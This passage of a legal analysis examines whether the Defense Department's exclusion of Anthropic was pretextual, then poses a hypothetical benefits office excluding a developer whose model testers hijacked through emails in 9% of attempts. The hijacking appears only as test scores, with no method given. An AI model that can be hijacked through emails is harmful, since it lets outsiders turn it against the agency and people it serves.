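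On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, the day after the determination, he emailed the company about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. These later dealings are weaker evidence of pretext than Michael's email, because Mythos was a different model and the White House may have disagreed with the department.

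The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

All this makes the sabotage theory hard to believe, but it is much weaker evidence that the department was punishing speech. If the real problem was the refused clause, Michael would naturally keep negotiating, since a signature would solve it. Lin considered this possibility and answered that officials were willing to make a private deal after punishing the company publicly. The evidence fits both her account and the D.C. Circuit's.

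Future developers may find pretext harder to prove under section 4713. Lin admitted Michael's email even though it was outside the official record, because courts can look beyond that record when there are signs of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit's record is narrower, and an official who is hiding a motive will not put evidence of it there.

### When an angry agency has real test results

No known court decision involves an agency that had both a grievance against an AI developer and good evidence that the developer's model was easy to hijack. Suppose a developer refuses to let a benefits office use its model to judge applicants by their social media posts, and the developer's chief executive publicly calls the plan cruel. Two months later, the office excludes the developer under section 4713. The office's memorandum does not mention the dispute. It accurately reports that testers using emails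 hijacked the developer's model in 9% of attempts and a competitor's in 3%.

If the office was angry only about the refused use, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests there was no retaliation for speech. The developer could still argue that the jailbreak results were a pretext and that the real reason was a contract dispute. In the D.C. Circuit, the office might be safer giving that reason openly, at least if the developer trains the restriction into the model, because the majority has already held that such restrictions can be a supply chain risk. Officials have more reason to cite jailbreaks when the restriction exists only in the contract, or when they use section 3252, which Lin held does not cover open disagreements over terms.

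If the public criticism was a substantial reason for the exclusion, the office has to prove that it would have excluded the developer anyway. The 9% score shows only that the office could have done so, and only if the statute covers jailbreaks. To show what it would have done, the office needs evidence of how it treats similar scores when no public criticism is involved. If another company's translation assistant scored 10% last year and the office only removed the assistant's access to the mailbox, that would be strong evidence that the office would not have excluded the developer over a 9% score.

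The closest precedent is probably *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), which Lin distinguished from Anthropic's case. The Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order that had a legitimate national security basis and no retaliatory language, despite hostile remarks in talking points issued with it. The benefits office's memorandum looks more like that order than Michael's memorandum does, because it gives a real security reason and doesn't mention the criticism. But any competent lawyer can keep insults out of a memorandum, so a court should give more weight to evidence that is harder to arrange afterwards.

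| Evidence | Suggests the office would have acted anyway | Suggests the quarrel was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| When the testing happened | Before the quarrel, or on a schedule set before it | Officials ordered it after the criticism |
| Treatment of rivals | The same attacks and the same limit for every model | Nobody tested the rivals, or one with a similar score stayed |
| Offer to fix the model | The office shared the attacks and tested the new version | The office ignored a fix that worked |
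| Scope of the ban | Uses in which a hijacked model could do serious harm | Harmless uses too, or business unrelated to the office |
| Who assessed the risk | Security staff with no part in the dispute | The official who was negotiating with the developer |

None of these is decisive by itself. A security team might happen to discover a serious flaw the week after a quarrel, and an agency shouldn't have to ignore that flaw. A broad ban might also reflect ordinary caution.

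An offer to ignore the test results if the developer accepts the disputed use would be especially damaging to the office. It would mean security was probably not the officials' reason, because signing a contract doesn't make a model harder to hijack. The department's offer to Anthropic was less revealing, because accepting the clause would have resolved at least part of the department's complaint.

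The case is hardest when anger at criticism from the developer's chief executive led the office to run the test, and the test then found a serious flaw. The office can truthfully say that it would exclude any developer whose model had that flaw. But on a strict reading of the "would have" standard, the developer should still win, because without the criticism there would have been no test and no exclusion. Otherwise officials could investigate only their critics and rely on finding a flaw, which they nearly always would with current language models.

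A ruling for the developer would not force an agency to keep a model that leaks case files, which judges would understandably hesitate to order. Lin's preliminary injunction in March did not require the Defense Department to use Claude and left it free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means. The benefits office could immediately disconnect the model from its mailbox, test every vendor's model against the same attacks, and apply the same limit to all of them. If the developer's model failed again, the developer's retaliation claim would be much weaker.
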